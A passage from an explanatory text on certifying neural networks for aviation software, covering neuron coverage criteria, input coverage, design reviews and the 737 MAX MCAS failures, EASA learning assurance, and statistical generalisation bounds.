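Researchers responded by measuring coverage inside the network. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's nodes, or neurons, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first coverage criterion made specifically for deep neural networks. Neuron coverage resembles statement coverage in that a neuron no test has activated may contribute to behaviour no test has examined.

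Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues proposed finer measures in *DeepGauge* (2018). One divides each neuron's range of outputs during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts the neurons whose outputs fall outside that range during the tests.

In *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sun, Huang and Kroening adapted MC/DC by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. In one version, the tests must include a pair of inputs between which one condition neuron switches on or off, the other neurons in its layer do not switch, and the decision neuron switches. Researchers have since proposed many other criteria. A survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), lists more than a dozen from 2017 to 2024.

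The toy network is small enough to check these criteria by hand. Suppose the alarm is required to sound when the descent rate is above 0.4 and the height is below 0.6. The alarm sounds whenever the network's score is above zero.

| Test | Descent rate | Height | Hidden node 1 | Hidden node 2 | Score | Alarm | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | On | Yes |
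| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −2.3 | Off | Yes |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | Off | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | On | Yes |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | On | No |

With a threshold of zero, tests 1 and 2 give full neuron coverage. Tests 1 to 4 also satisfy the adapted form of MC/DC, because only node 2 switches between tests 1 and 3, only node 1 switches between tests 2 and 4, and the alarm changes in both cases. The network passes all four tests, yet test 5 shows that it sounds the alarm at the top of the height range if the aircraft is descending fast enough.

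Dividing the hidden nodes' outputs into finer sections would not have led a tester to this fault, because in test 5 node 1 produces 1.0, as in test 1, and node 2 produces 0.1, as in test 4. Requiring every on-off combination of the two nodes would not have helped either, because tests 1 to 4 include all three combinations that can occur. The fault comes from the size of the weights, and it affects some inputs within a combination but not others.

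### Whether the criteria predict faults

Early studies found many faults with tests that had high neuron coverage, but most of those faults were adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network go wrong. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues argued that the deliberate search for such inputs, rather than the high coverage, had probably exposed the faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether higher coverage helps tests find defects in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They added a term rewarding higher neuron coverage to existing attack methods, and the resulting tests found fewer defects and looked less natural.

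Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, extended the question to language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama 2. For classification tasks, they took 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and made two altered copies of the set. In the first copy, small changes such as a typing error left the model's answer the same, while in the second, similar changes made it wrong. If coverage responds to faults, adding the second copy should raise it much more than adding the first.

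Harmful changes raised coverage only slightly more than harmless ones. The difference averaged about 0.3 percentage points over 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model type. For models that generate text one piece at a time, harmless changes raised one boundary measure by 21.6 points and harmful ones raised it by 22.1. Neuron coverage with a high threshold separated the two better on the same models, rising by 1.9 points for harmless changes and 4.1 for harmful ones. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so the criteria are somewhat sensitive to errors, but most of the increase came from adding new inputs.

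In the same experiments, coverage depended heavily on the threshold. The original texts covered 96.6% of Llama 2's neurons at a threshold of 0.25, but only 37.1% at 0.75. For BERT, coverage was already 100% at the lower threshold, so further tests could not increase it. A certifier would have no obvious reason to prefer one threshold to another.

Ren and colleagues had better results when they compared coverage with the variety of a test set. Coverage tracked how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of the 33 combinations, and how many categories they came from in 30. Using coverage to guide the generation of new tests increased the number of adversarial examples by less than 5%. Ren and colleagues recommend coverage as a complement to other methods.

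More sophisticated measures also have problems. NLC, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, uses the spread of the neurons' outputs instead of thresholds. Kim and colleagues point out that its value can fall when testers add tests. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100, but adding tests that produce 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the result by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

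Kim and colleagues also object to judging a coverage criterion by the faults it finds, because a test set made up only of unusual cases may reveal many faults while covering little of a network's ordinary behaviour. The same is true of conventional software. This objection fairly defends neuron coverage against some of the experiments, but it does not make the measure useful for certification. Conventional coverage is useful there because engineers can resolve each gap, which they could not do with neuron coverage even if it predicted faults well. When a neuron stays inactive in every test, nobody can say whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the neuron is superfluous, because the neuron does not trace to any requirement. Removing it would not change any test result, but it might respond to a rare and dangerous situation.

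### Covering the input domain

Another approach is to measure how much of the input range the tests cover, without looking inside the network. For the toy network, a grid with steps of 0.1 in descent rate and height has 121 points, and testing them all would reveal the false alarm in test 5. Cofer lists this kind of testing among the methods that can work for some low-complexity systems, where tests can cover the operating conditions at high resolution.

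The number of tests rises very quickly with the number of inputs. The helicopter weight estimator in the previous section has 14 × 25 = 350 inputs. Even if each could take only two values, there would be more than 10¹⁰⁵ combinations. A camera image has thousands of pixels, and almost all combinations of pixel values are meaningless noise.

For images, Cofer suggests moving from "pixel space" to "scenario space", where engineers describe each scene by a few factors. For an airport sign, these might be distance, angle, light, weather and the state of the sign. Five factors with ten values each give 100,000 possible scenes. Testers can use fewer by requiring only that each pair of values from different factors occur together in some test, which takes at least 100 tests.

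Kim and colleagues describe a method, input domain coverage, that finds the factors automatically. A second neural network compresses the inputs into a small set of features, and testers measure how many combinations of feature values the tests include. They report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection, whereas the neuron criteria mostly do not. But the features come from example data, so a condition absent from the data will probably be absent from the features too.

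Input coverage measures the tests against a description of the system's operating conditions, while structural coverage measures them against the implementation. Testers of conventional software already do something like measuring input coverage when they choose normal and abnormal inputs for each requirement. They then measure structural coverage because even thorough requirement-based tests cannot show that the code does nothing beyond the requirements. Better input coverage strengthens the requirement-based tests but does not replace structural coverage. Regulators ask a similar question about training data when they ask whether the data are complete enough for the intended conditions.

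In the horn program, nobody had listed airspeed as a factor that could affect the horn, but line 5 was in the code, and the coverage tool marked it as unexecuted. By contrast, if testers of a sign detector have not listed snow in the background as a factor, they can cover every combination of their five factors and get no indication that a sixth one matters.

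## Design reviews, and what a reviewer can learn about a network

Tracing and coverage can expose code that nobody justified or tested, but neither can show that a requirement is bad. For that, DO-178C relies on people to check the requirements, design and code for mistakes.

### What reviewers check

At Level C and above, reviewers compare each document with the one it came from. For example, they check the code against the low-level requirements, and the low-level requirements against the high-level ones. They also check that each document is accurate, consistent, verifiable and in line with the project's standards.

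The landing-gear horn illustrates these terms. "Flaps in the landing position" is not accurate enough to program, so LLR-2 sets the angle at 30 degrees. Two requirements would be inconsistent if one measured height from the ground and the other from sea level. "Sound the horn within half a second" is verifiable, but "sound the horn promptly" is not, because no test can settle whether the program does it. The standards are rules that the developers write down before they start. Coding rules often require braces around whatever an "if" controls, and lines 1 and 5 of the horn program would break such a rule because they have none.

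A good reviewer also finds problems that the other checks miss. LLR-4 requires the program to keep the last valid height if the sensor fails. It has a source line and a passing test, and the coverage tool reports no gap. But a reviewer might ask what happens if the sensor has already failed when the computer starts. The program would then have no valid height to keep and may compare an arbitrary number with 500 feet.

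People who misread a requirement while writing code will probably misread it again while checking the code. At Levels A and B, DO-178C therefore requires independence for the most important checks, meaning that someone other than the author does them. Level C requires most of the same reviews but lets authors review their own work.

The certification authority checks samples of this work rather than repeating all of it. The FAA can audit a software project at four points, which it calls stages of involvement. The first audit covers the plans; the second covers the requirements, design and code; the third covers the tests and their results; and the last covers the finished product and any known faults still in it. Auditors might pick ten requirements, follow each one down to its code and tests, and ask the engineers to explain what the auditors find.

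If everyone does this well, at least two people have understood each part of a Level A program, and an outsider has understood a few parts. None of these steps requires anyone to understand the whole program, or to ask whether the top-level system requirements are safe.

### What the regulator knew about the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tend to pitch the nose up when the wings meet the air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS measured the angle using only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to counter it. Both aircraft crashed,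 killing 346 people.

*Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021) traces the problem to the hazard assessment. Boeing rated an MCAS failure as major, partly because MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, and partly because Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the fault. That rating led to Level C. For a Level C project by an established supplier, the FAA would not have taken part directly in the stage audits. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA would have overseen the work instead.

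Boeing then found in testing that MCAS was too weak at low speeds, and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, reports in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the safety assessment covered revision C of the requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The team saw no documented safety analysis of revision D or E, because Boeing considered high speed the critical case.

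The team concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness of the MCAS function". Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but separate groups received only fragments of the information. They could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500. The team believed that if the FAA's specialists had known the details, they would probably have demanded further analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main pitch control.

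The design records existed, but nobody at the FAA had put them together. The same may have been true inside Boeing. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says in a heading that the chief project engineer approved MCAS "Without Fully Understanding It".

Most accounts hold that the MCAS code was correct. Daniels (2020), in *Correctness by Construction*, wrote that there was no evidence that the software failed to meet its requirements, which "specified unsafe behaviour". The House committee, however, wrote in a heading that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements. Both can be right if Daniels means the detailed requirements for the software and the committee means broader requirements for the function.

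Accounts also differ on whether anyone considered repeated activation. Hampton and Daniels write that nobody did. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing did, but judged several activations no worse than one because it assumed the crew would restore the trim each time. If so, the mistake was in an assumption about pilots. Boeing recorded such assumptions separately from the requirements, so reviewers of the requirements would not easily see them. Appicharla (2023), in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, objects more generally that blaming the requirements leaves out the human and organisational causes behind them.

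Another fault on the same aircraft was one where the software did not meet its requirements. A message warning that the two angle sensors disagreed was supposed to be standard on every aircraft. While fixing something else, the supplier accidentally made the message depend on an optional display. Boeing's tests of the fix missed this, and the message did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Like line 5 of the horn program, the extra condition had no requirement behind it, and conventional certification did not catch it.

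After the crashes, the FAA set up an independent board whose members were not routinely involved in certifying the aircraft. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), the board's job was to challenge the assumptions and design decisions Boeing had made under the usual FAA office's oversight. It listed 11 items that needed action before the aircraft could return to service. One was to explain an error in Boeing's analysis of how the stabiliser could run away at low altitude. By then Boeing had rewritten MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once per event, and never to move the stabiliser further than the pilots could counter with the control column. A reviewer can find each of these rules in the design and connect it to the accidents.

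### The evidence that process standards work

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, found little evidence that certification makes software dependable. The committee noted that evaluators reached very different results under DO-178B. The standard contained few detailed criteria for developers' own standards and checklists, and it offered no way to settle disagreements about them. One evaluator might therefore accept what another would list as numerous deficiencies.

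The committee also cited a study that compared systems certified to Levels A and B and found no discernible difference in their remaining faults, some of which were serious and related to safety. MC/DC is the main difference between the levels, so the committee inferred that MC/DC, at least as practised on those systems, did little to expose serious faults. This is a single study, and it can't show what faults the Level A systems would have had without the extra work. If those systems were harder to write, an equal number of faults might even be evidence that the extra work helped.

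Certification in computer security had a worse record. The committee found that a product could pass an evaluation under the main international scheme without the evaluators understanding in depth how it worked, because they concentrated on documents written for them. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars to have Windows 2000 evaluated. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities when it had not yet been evaluated. Microsoft attributed the improvement to fewer coding errors, which the evaluation did not examine.

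Defenders of DO-178 can point to aviation's safety record. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported a worldwide five-year average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The National Research Council accepted that airborne software had an excellent record and that many in the field credited the standard for it, but did not regard the record as proof that any particular procedure was necessary. It suggested that the standard might work indirectly, by sustaining a culture in which developers act cautiously, distrust their intuition and value others' criticism.

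If the culture is responsible for the record, a team that trains neural networks could adopt that culture and lose little by missing a few objectives, but if the objectives are responsible, missing them is dangerous. We can't tell from the record which explanation is right, because the same teams had both. The committee recommended stating explicitly what a system must be relied on to do, giving evidence for each claim, and having experts argue that the evidence is enough. Developers of a neural network could do this too, though they would still have to find the evidence.

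### What a reviewer can inspect in a network

A reviewer of a neural network has plenty to read:

| Item | What a reviewer can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Whether the inputs and outputs match the requirements | Whether the task needs this many layers and nodes |
| Training code | Whether it calculates errors and adjusts weights correctly | What the network learned |
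| Training data | Whether the labels are right and the stated conditions are present | Which features of the data the network relies on |
| Weights | Whether the file is the one that training produced | Why a weight has its value |
| Test results | Whether the tests come from requirements and the results can be repeated | What the network does with other inputs |

The usual criteria are of little use for judging a network's weights. A reviewer can check that each weight is a valid number in the right format, but cannot judge whether a weight of 1.46 is accurate, because no document specifies what it should be. If the developers kept complete logs, the reviewer could replay the training and list every adjustment to that weight. This would explain how the weight got its value, but not what it contributes to the task.

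Developers also correct a network differently from conventional software. Boeing's engineers could change MCAS by adding a comparison between two sensors. If a reviewer suspects that the airport-sign detector ignores signs with snow behind them, the developers have no rule to delete. They can add snowy images and retrain the network, but retraining may alter every weight, so the earlier reviews of its behaviour no longer apply.

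### Development explainability

The European regulator EASA tried to give reviewers some of the missing insight in a 2024 concept paper. The paper sets objectives for development explainability, which is information that lets engineers and certifiers see how a model produces its results. It also includes safety investigators among the people who need such information. The paper anticipates future requirements but is not yet definitive guidance.

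The applicant first lists these people and their expertise, then states what each needs to know and chooses methods that provide it. The information should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help find bias left in the trained model, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. Tracing and coverage provide similar support for conventional code.

For the methods, EASA refers to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), its joint study with the Swiss company Daedalean. The study cautions that "explainability" has different and sometimes conflicting meanings. Some methods describe the model as a whole. For networks that process images, engineers can display the filters, small grids of weights that the network slides across a picture. They can also search for the inputs that activate a chosen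 neuron most strongly, or generate images that represent what it responds to.

Other methods explain a single result. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influenced the answer, and an activation display shows which neurons responded. A local approximation replaces the network near one input with a formula simple enough to read. EASA presents all these methods as examples and expects research to change them.

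An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network actually computes. The toy warning network is small enough to give a perfectly faithful one. For a descent rate of 0.6 and a height of 0.2, the second hidden node is off, and the network's arithmetic reduces to:

score = 3 × descent rate − 1.5 × height − 0.5

A reviewer would probably approve of this formula. A faster descent makes the alarm more likely, and a greater height makes it less likely. Now take the false alarm from the previous section, where both inputs are 1.0 and the alarm should be silent. Both nodes are on, and the formula becomes:

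score = 5 × descent rate − 3.5 × height − 0.7

The signs are the same, so the explanation looks just as sensible, but the answer is wrong because of the numbers' relative sizes. A reviewer could find the error by calculating from this formula that, at the maximum height, the alarm sounds whenever the descent rate exceeds 0.84, and comparing that with the requirement. This is possible with two inputs and two hidden nodes. A saliency map would not reveal the error because it shows only which inputs mattered most.

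Explanations of large networks may also be unfaithful. Engineers often make a local approximation by sampling inputs around the one they want to explain and fitting a formula to the network's outputs. If the samples come from both sides of the point where the second node switches on, the fitted slopes could fall between the two sets above and match neither.

Explaining single results is also less useful for discovering unknown behaviour. If the sign detector misses a sign in the snow, a saliency map might highlight the snow and help the engineers see why. But they would need a snowy image to make the map, and an ordinary test on that image would already have revealed the failure. Methods that search for what activates a neuron are more promising because they do not depend on someone having thought of the right image. But someone would still have to recognise the resulting pattern as snow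 and work out how the neuron's response affects the final answer.

EASA acknowledges that learning assurance, its programme of checks on data and training, may not make the inner design of a complex model transparent enough. Its explainability objectives therefore include measures that do not require understanding the weights. The system should give a confidence level for each output. It should also monitor and record whether its inputs are within the intended operating conditions and whether its outputs and confidence levels are within specified limits. These measures can warn a crew or an investigator that something is wrong, but a reviewer cannot learn from them why any part of the design is the way it is.

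### Judging a function by its behaviour or by its design

Some engineers doubt that reviewers need such reasons. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) describes a panel at a business aviation conference where Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace said that his company verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice". He argued that pilots do not care whether a function is a neural network, as long as it works and they get an alert if it fails. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation also said that tuning a filter mathematically and teaching it with data are both valid.

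DO-178C is already consistent with Ford's view at Level D, where the authority can treat a program almost as a black box. The 737 MAX crashes also give his view some support, because design records did not prevent them and a test of behaviour had pointed to the danger. Hampton and Daniels report that in 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic.

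Engineers who want design evidence reply that testing cannot reach every rare case. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that tests based on requirements and intended functions may miss chains of failures if the list of hazards is incomplete. Testing alone would have exposed the danger of MCAS only if someone had thought to combine a false sensor reading with a crew distracted by other alarms. A reviewer who knew that MCAS relied on one sensor and could act repeatedly might have seen the danger without a test.

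Ford's strongest argument is that the networks he has in mind are frozen, so test results are repeatable. But repeatable results don't establish what a network will do with an untested input. Other members of the panel wanted more than good test results. Durand said that developers must prove that their training data represent the conditions of use, and that other layers of the system must detect and isolate a model's faults. Wes Ryan of Northrop Grumman, who had spent 20 years at the FAA, said the hard part was proving predictability, not performance.

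The FAA has supported a possible middle way called the Overarching Properties, which Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, applied to a network that identifies lights and other devices connected to an aircraft computer. An applicant has to show three things:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is what people actually want.
- **Correctness:** the implementation behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions.
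- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the specified behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Behavioural tests can support the claim of correctness. Innocuity is harder to show, because the applicant has to identify the parts of the network that the specified behaviour does not require, and nobody knows which weights those are.

Supporters of networks can still object that authorities approve conventional programs of several million lines, which no one person fully understands. The usual answer is that people can understand a large program in parts. Each module has a stated function and a defined interface with the others, so an engineer can check one module while relying only on what the others are required to do. The National Research Council recommended this kind of modularity because it reduces unexpected interactions and helps keep failures local.

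MCAS shows how that answer can fail. Different people knew about the sensor, the low-speed limit and the assumptions about pilots, but the danger came from the combination. *5 Criteria for Credibility*, a set of slides that draws on the National Research Council's work, calls it dangerous if no single person understands the whole case for a system's safety. Understanding that case is more realistic than understanding every line of code, because the case can rest on a few critical properties.

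Networks are still harder to review than large programs. Investigators could take MCAS apart, identify the missing connections and specify new rules. An engineer can also break a network down into neurons and calculate what each one does, but a neuron usually has no specified function to check the result against. Engineers can specify a function for the whole network and treat it as one module of a larger system. They can then review everything around it in the usual way, but what they know about the module itself still comes mainly from its data and tests.

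## Learning assurance: checking the data and the training

The idea behind learning assurance is to check a network's data and tests as rigorously as DO-178C requires for a design, since reviewers may know the network mainly through them. EASA defines learning assurance as all the planned and systematic actions used to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component should meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", generalise well enough to new inputs, and be robust.

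This wording closely follows the older definition of development assurance, with two changes. The errors are now in the learning process rather than in the requirements, design and implementation, and the component only has to reach a certain level of performance. If the landing-gear horn stays silent at 400 feet with the gear up, the program has a bug, however rarely this happens. But a sign detector that misses two signs in a hundred may still meet its requirements.

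The approach came out of two studies by EASA and Daedalean, which was developing camera systems for aircraft and hoped to certify them. According to Cima and colleagues, the first study ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a visual landing system as its example. It examined how well networks generalise and produced the W-shaped process, which EASA expected to be key to approving machine learning in safety-critical uses. The second study, which ended in May 2021, used a system that spots other aircraft. It covered moving a trained model onto aircraft hardware, explainability and safety assessment. EASA then turned the results into a list of objectives in its non-binding concept papers.

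### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from system requirements through detailed design to code at the bottom, and the right arm runs back up through tests at each level. EASA's process puts two Vs side by side. The first goes down from the requirements for the learned component to training and back up to verification of the trained model. The second goes down to the code for the aircraft's computer and back up through tests on that computer. System engineers still write and verify the system requirements in the usual way.

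The table sets each step beside the conventional demand it comes closest to replacing.

| Step | Evidence | Closest conventional demand |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the learned component | Reviewed requirements and a stated range of operating conditions | High-level requirements |
| Data management | Data requirements, three datasets, and records of sources, labels and processing | Low-level requirements and their traces |
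| Preparation for training | Choice of model type, training algorithm and settings, with error limits | Plans and design standards |
| Training | Training curves, validation results, evidence that training is reproducible | Writing the detailed design |
| Verification of the trained model | Test results, stability and robustness checks, generalisation bounds | Review of low-level against high-level requirements |
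| Conversion to deployable code | List of every transformation and its effect, plus ordinary software evidence | Source code, with its reviews and traces |
| Verification on the target computer | The same tests, repeated on the aircraft's hardware | Tests of the object code |
| Independent check of data and learning | Confirmation that data and tests cover the requirements and conditions | Coverage analysis |

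The conversion and target steps, which include semantics preservation, are close to conventional practice. The steps for data, the trained model and the independent check differ from it much more.

### Stating the conditions

The learned component consists of the model and the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Its requirements cover the usual matters of safety, function and interfaces, as well as how the component should detect inputs outside its intended conditions.

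EASA asks for two descriptions of those conditions, an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain for the learned component. For a sign detector, the second might add the camera's brightness and contrast, and blur from vibration. One limit can depend on another, so the detector might have to work at 75 metres in clear air but only at 40 metres in fog. Developers can also narrow the range of conditions if the model performs badly in part of it.

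EASA expects experts to review the list of conditions but does not prescribe how to write it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method adapted from road vehicles. Developers sort the conditions into scenery, environment and moving objects, then record in a table which values are included and which are excluded. The researchers tried this on a collision-avoidance system, and their definition of the domain was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task. They also note that a domain is complete only if it omits no attribute relevant to safety. A structured list makes omissions less likely, but experts still have to think of each attribute.

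EASA's objectives also keep the rule about derived requirements. Suppose the developers of a sign detector discard images with strong glare because they are hard to label. This decision doesn't come from a higher-level requirement, and it may make the detector unreliable when the aircraft taxis towards a low sun. The developers would have to report the resulting requirement to the safety engineers. This works for decisions that people make, but not for rules the network learns in training.

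### Tracing, completeness and representativeness

Developers then write requirements for the data, including accuracy, resolution, label quality, origin and protection against corruption. In safety-related uses, no item in the test set may also appear in the training set or in the validation set, which developers use for tuning.

The records must let an auditor trace the model on the aircraft back through the datasets and processing steps to the original recordings. Each step must be reproducible. If someone finds that one labeller confused two types of sign, the developers can identify every affected image and every version of the model trained on those images. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that this traceability helps engineers and auditors find the root cause of an anomaly.

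Unlike a conventional trace, which gives the reason for a line of code, a data trace mostly gives a history. Developers can justify including an image, for example because the domain covers fog at dusk, but they cannot say which part of the network's behaviour came from it.

Completeness means that the data cover the whole operational design domain. Developers can check this by dividing each factor into ranges and counting the examples in each combination. For the toy warning network, ten ranges of descent rate and ten of height make 100 combinations. If the combination where the network gave its false alarm had no training examples, the developers would see that they needed to collect some.

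For camera images, the boxes cover only the listed factors, and EASA acknowledges that nobody can codify every possible background. EASA suggests adding a function that estimates how likely data are to come from the intended conditions. Developers check that the function gives a high probability for data from those conditions and a low one for other data. This check requires examples of both kinds of data, but the examples don't have to be labeled.

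A dataset is representative if conditions appear in it in the same proportions as in service. Suppose 2% of signs appear in fog. A dataset with equal numbers of foggy, rainy and sunny images may be complete, but an average error measured on it gives fog far too much weight. A set of 10,000 images with the right proportions contains only 200 foggy ones, which may be too few to judge the detector's performance in fog. Developers can compare proportions with standard statistical tests if they know the true proportions, but EASA considers getting reliable information about them one of the major difficulties.

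EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), to find practical methods for these objectives. It chose three test cases: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The project's final report, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. No tool the researchers tried could isolate even some of these factors. They found most of the methods useful for organising an assessment, but the results were "fuzzy" and needed rigorous expert analysis. On speech data, the methods gave no helpful results.

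The completeness of a dataset is harder to measure than structural coverage. Two teams assessing whether a set of runway images is complete might reasonably disagree, and neither could fully list what is missing. If they measured the statement coverage of the same program with the same tests, they should get the same figure, and they could list the lines that no test reached.

### Checking the training and the trained model

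Before training, developers record their choices, such as the type of model, how the algorithm measures error and how it sets the starting weights. After training, they have to show that the process is reproducible. They also retrain the model with some examples replaced, a few labelling errors added or different random starting weights, to see how much the result depends on chance.

DO-178C has no close counterpart to this check. The check gives a reviewer some insight, because if the results change a lot, the network's behaviour depends on chance factors in training. Similar results are less informative, because two versions of a sign detector could each miss 2% of signs but miss different ones. The comparison therefore has to cover more than the average error rate.

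Developers then test the trained model against its requirements and check its stability and robustness. EASA uses "stability" for how the model handles ordinary fluctuations, such as sensor noise, and "robustness" for how it handles adverse conditions, including snow, fog, inputs from outside the domain, and inputs designed to make it fail. Testers of conventional software also try abnormal inputs, but a neural network needs more of these tests because a tiny change in an image can reverse its answer.

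Galibert and colleagues found that engineers can currently verify most stability and robustness properties only locally, meaning near a chosen input. For example, they might establish that no brightness change of up to 5% alters the model's answer for one image, but this would not guarantee the same for other images. Engineers can sometimes verify the whole input range, but only for models with few inputs.

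After conversion, developers repeat the tests on the aircraft's computer and with the real sensors. The last step, the independent check of data and learning, includes confirming that the tests cover every requirement and every pair of operating parameters, and that the stability checks cover the whole domain. EASA counts this as evidence that the model has no unintended behaviour, but like input coverage, it does not measure the implementation.

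### How much a test result guarantees

In one of its objectives, EASA asks for quantified generalisation bounds, which are limits on how much worse a model may perform in service than it did during development. The simplest kind uses only the test set.

Suppose a frozen network gets a certain share of *n* independent test images wrong. Its true error rate is the share it would get wrong among all the images it could meet in service. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the true rate exceeds the measured rate by more than a margin ε:

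chance ≤ e^(−2nε²)

To be 99% confident, set this chance to *d* = 0.01 and solve for the margin:

ε = √(ln(1/*d*) / (2*n*))

The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.605. For 10,000 images, we divide this by 20,000 to get 0.00023, then take the square root to get 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points. If the network got 2% of the test images wrong, its true error rate is below about 3.5%, with 99% confidence.

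The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes four times as many. A test with no errors gives a tighter result. A network with a true error rate of *p* gets all *n* images right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so about 4.6/*p* images without an error are enough to rule out that rate with 99% confidence.

| Margin or error rate | Images needed for this margin | Images needed to rule out this error rate, if none is wrong |
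|---|---|---|
| 1.5 in 100 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 million | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 23 billion | 460,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion billion | 4.6 billion |

Aviation sets tolerable failure rates per hour, such as one major failure in 100,000 flight hours, while these error rates are per image. A detector that takes 100 milliseconds per image processes 36,000 images an hour. If every wrong answer caused a failure, a rate of one per 100,000 hours would allow only one wrong answer in 3.6 billion images.

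This overstates the problem, because a single wrong answer need not matter. The sign detector has half a second to find a sign, enough time to process five images. If each image had a 3.5% chance of error and the errors were independent, the detector would get all five wrong for about one sign in 19 million. But the five images show the same sign in the same light, so whatever hides it in the first will probably hide it in the others. The safety engineers need to know how correlated these errors are, which the bound does not provide.

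The bound also depends on conditions that are easy to break:

- **The images must be independent.** If 10,000 video frames come from 100 taxi runs, the effective sample may be closer to 100, which would widen the margin to about 15 points.
- **The images must be representative.** If the test set comes from summer and the aircraft flies in winter, the bound does not apply.
- **The developers must not choose the model by its test score.** If they try 20 models on the same test set and keep the best, the margin grows to about 1.9 points.

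Cima and colleagues allow developers to test several models on one test set, but only under careful control. EASA warns that developers who improve a model after a bad result may need a new test set.

Even when all these conditions hold, the bound applies only to the average error over all operating conditions, so it can be low for a detector that always fails in one of them. Suppose one sign in 200 has snow behind it and the detector misses all of those signs. Those misses add only half a percentage point to the average error, well within the margin of 1.5 points.

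### Bounds from the training data

Other bounds use the training data, which would spare developers the cost of a huge test set. They have to allow for the model's flexibility, since a flexible model can fit its training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that a type of model can separate into two classes in every possible way, given the right weights. For straight lines on a flat surface, it is three. EASA gives this formula for the margin, where *v* is the VC dimension and *N* the number of training examples:

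margin = √((*v* × ln(2*N*/*v*) + ln(1/*d*)) / *N*)

With a million training examples and a VC dimension of 100,000, which is modest for a modern network, the margin is 55 percentage points. Reducing it to 1.5 points would take about five billion examples. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large models unless the amount of training data is unreasonably large. For now, it points applicants to bounds based on the test set.

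In the MLEAP project, Galibert and colleagues tried several newer bounds on their aviation cases. They obtained precise limits on the gap between performance in development and in service for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. They also warned that some published measures of generalisation go down when actual generalisation improves. They therefore recommend combining bounds with simulation, other statistical tests and an analysis of the errors, including, for instance, how the errors of a 95% accurate model are distributed.

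Learning assurance produces a measured error rate, which conventional software lacks. Developers must provide this rate for the safety assessment. If a detector misses 3% of signs, for example, safety engineers can design the rest of the system to allow for those misses.

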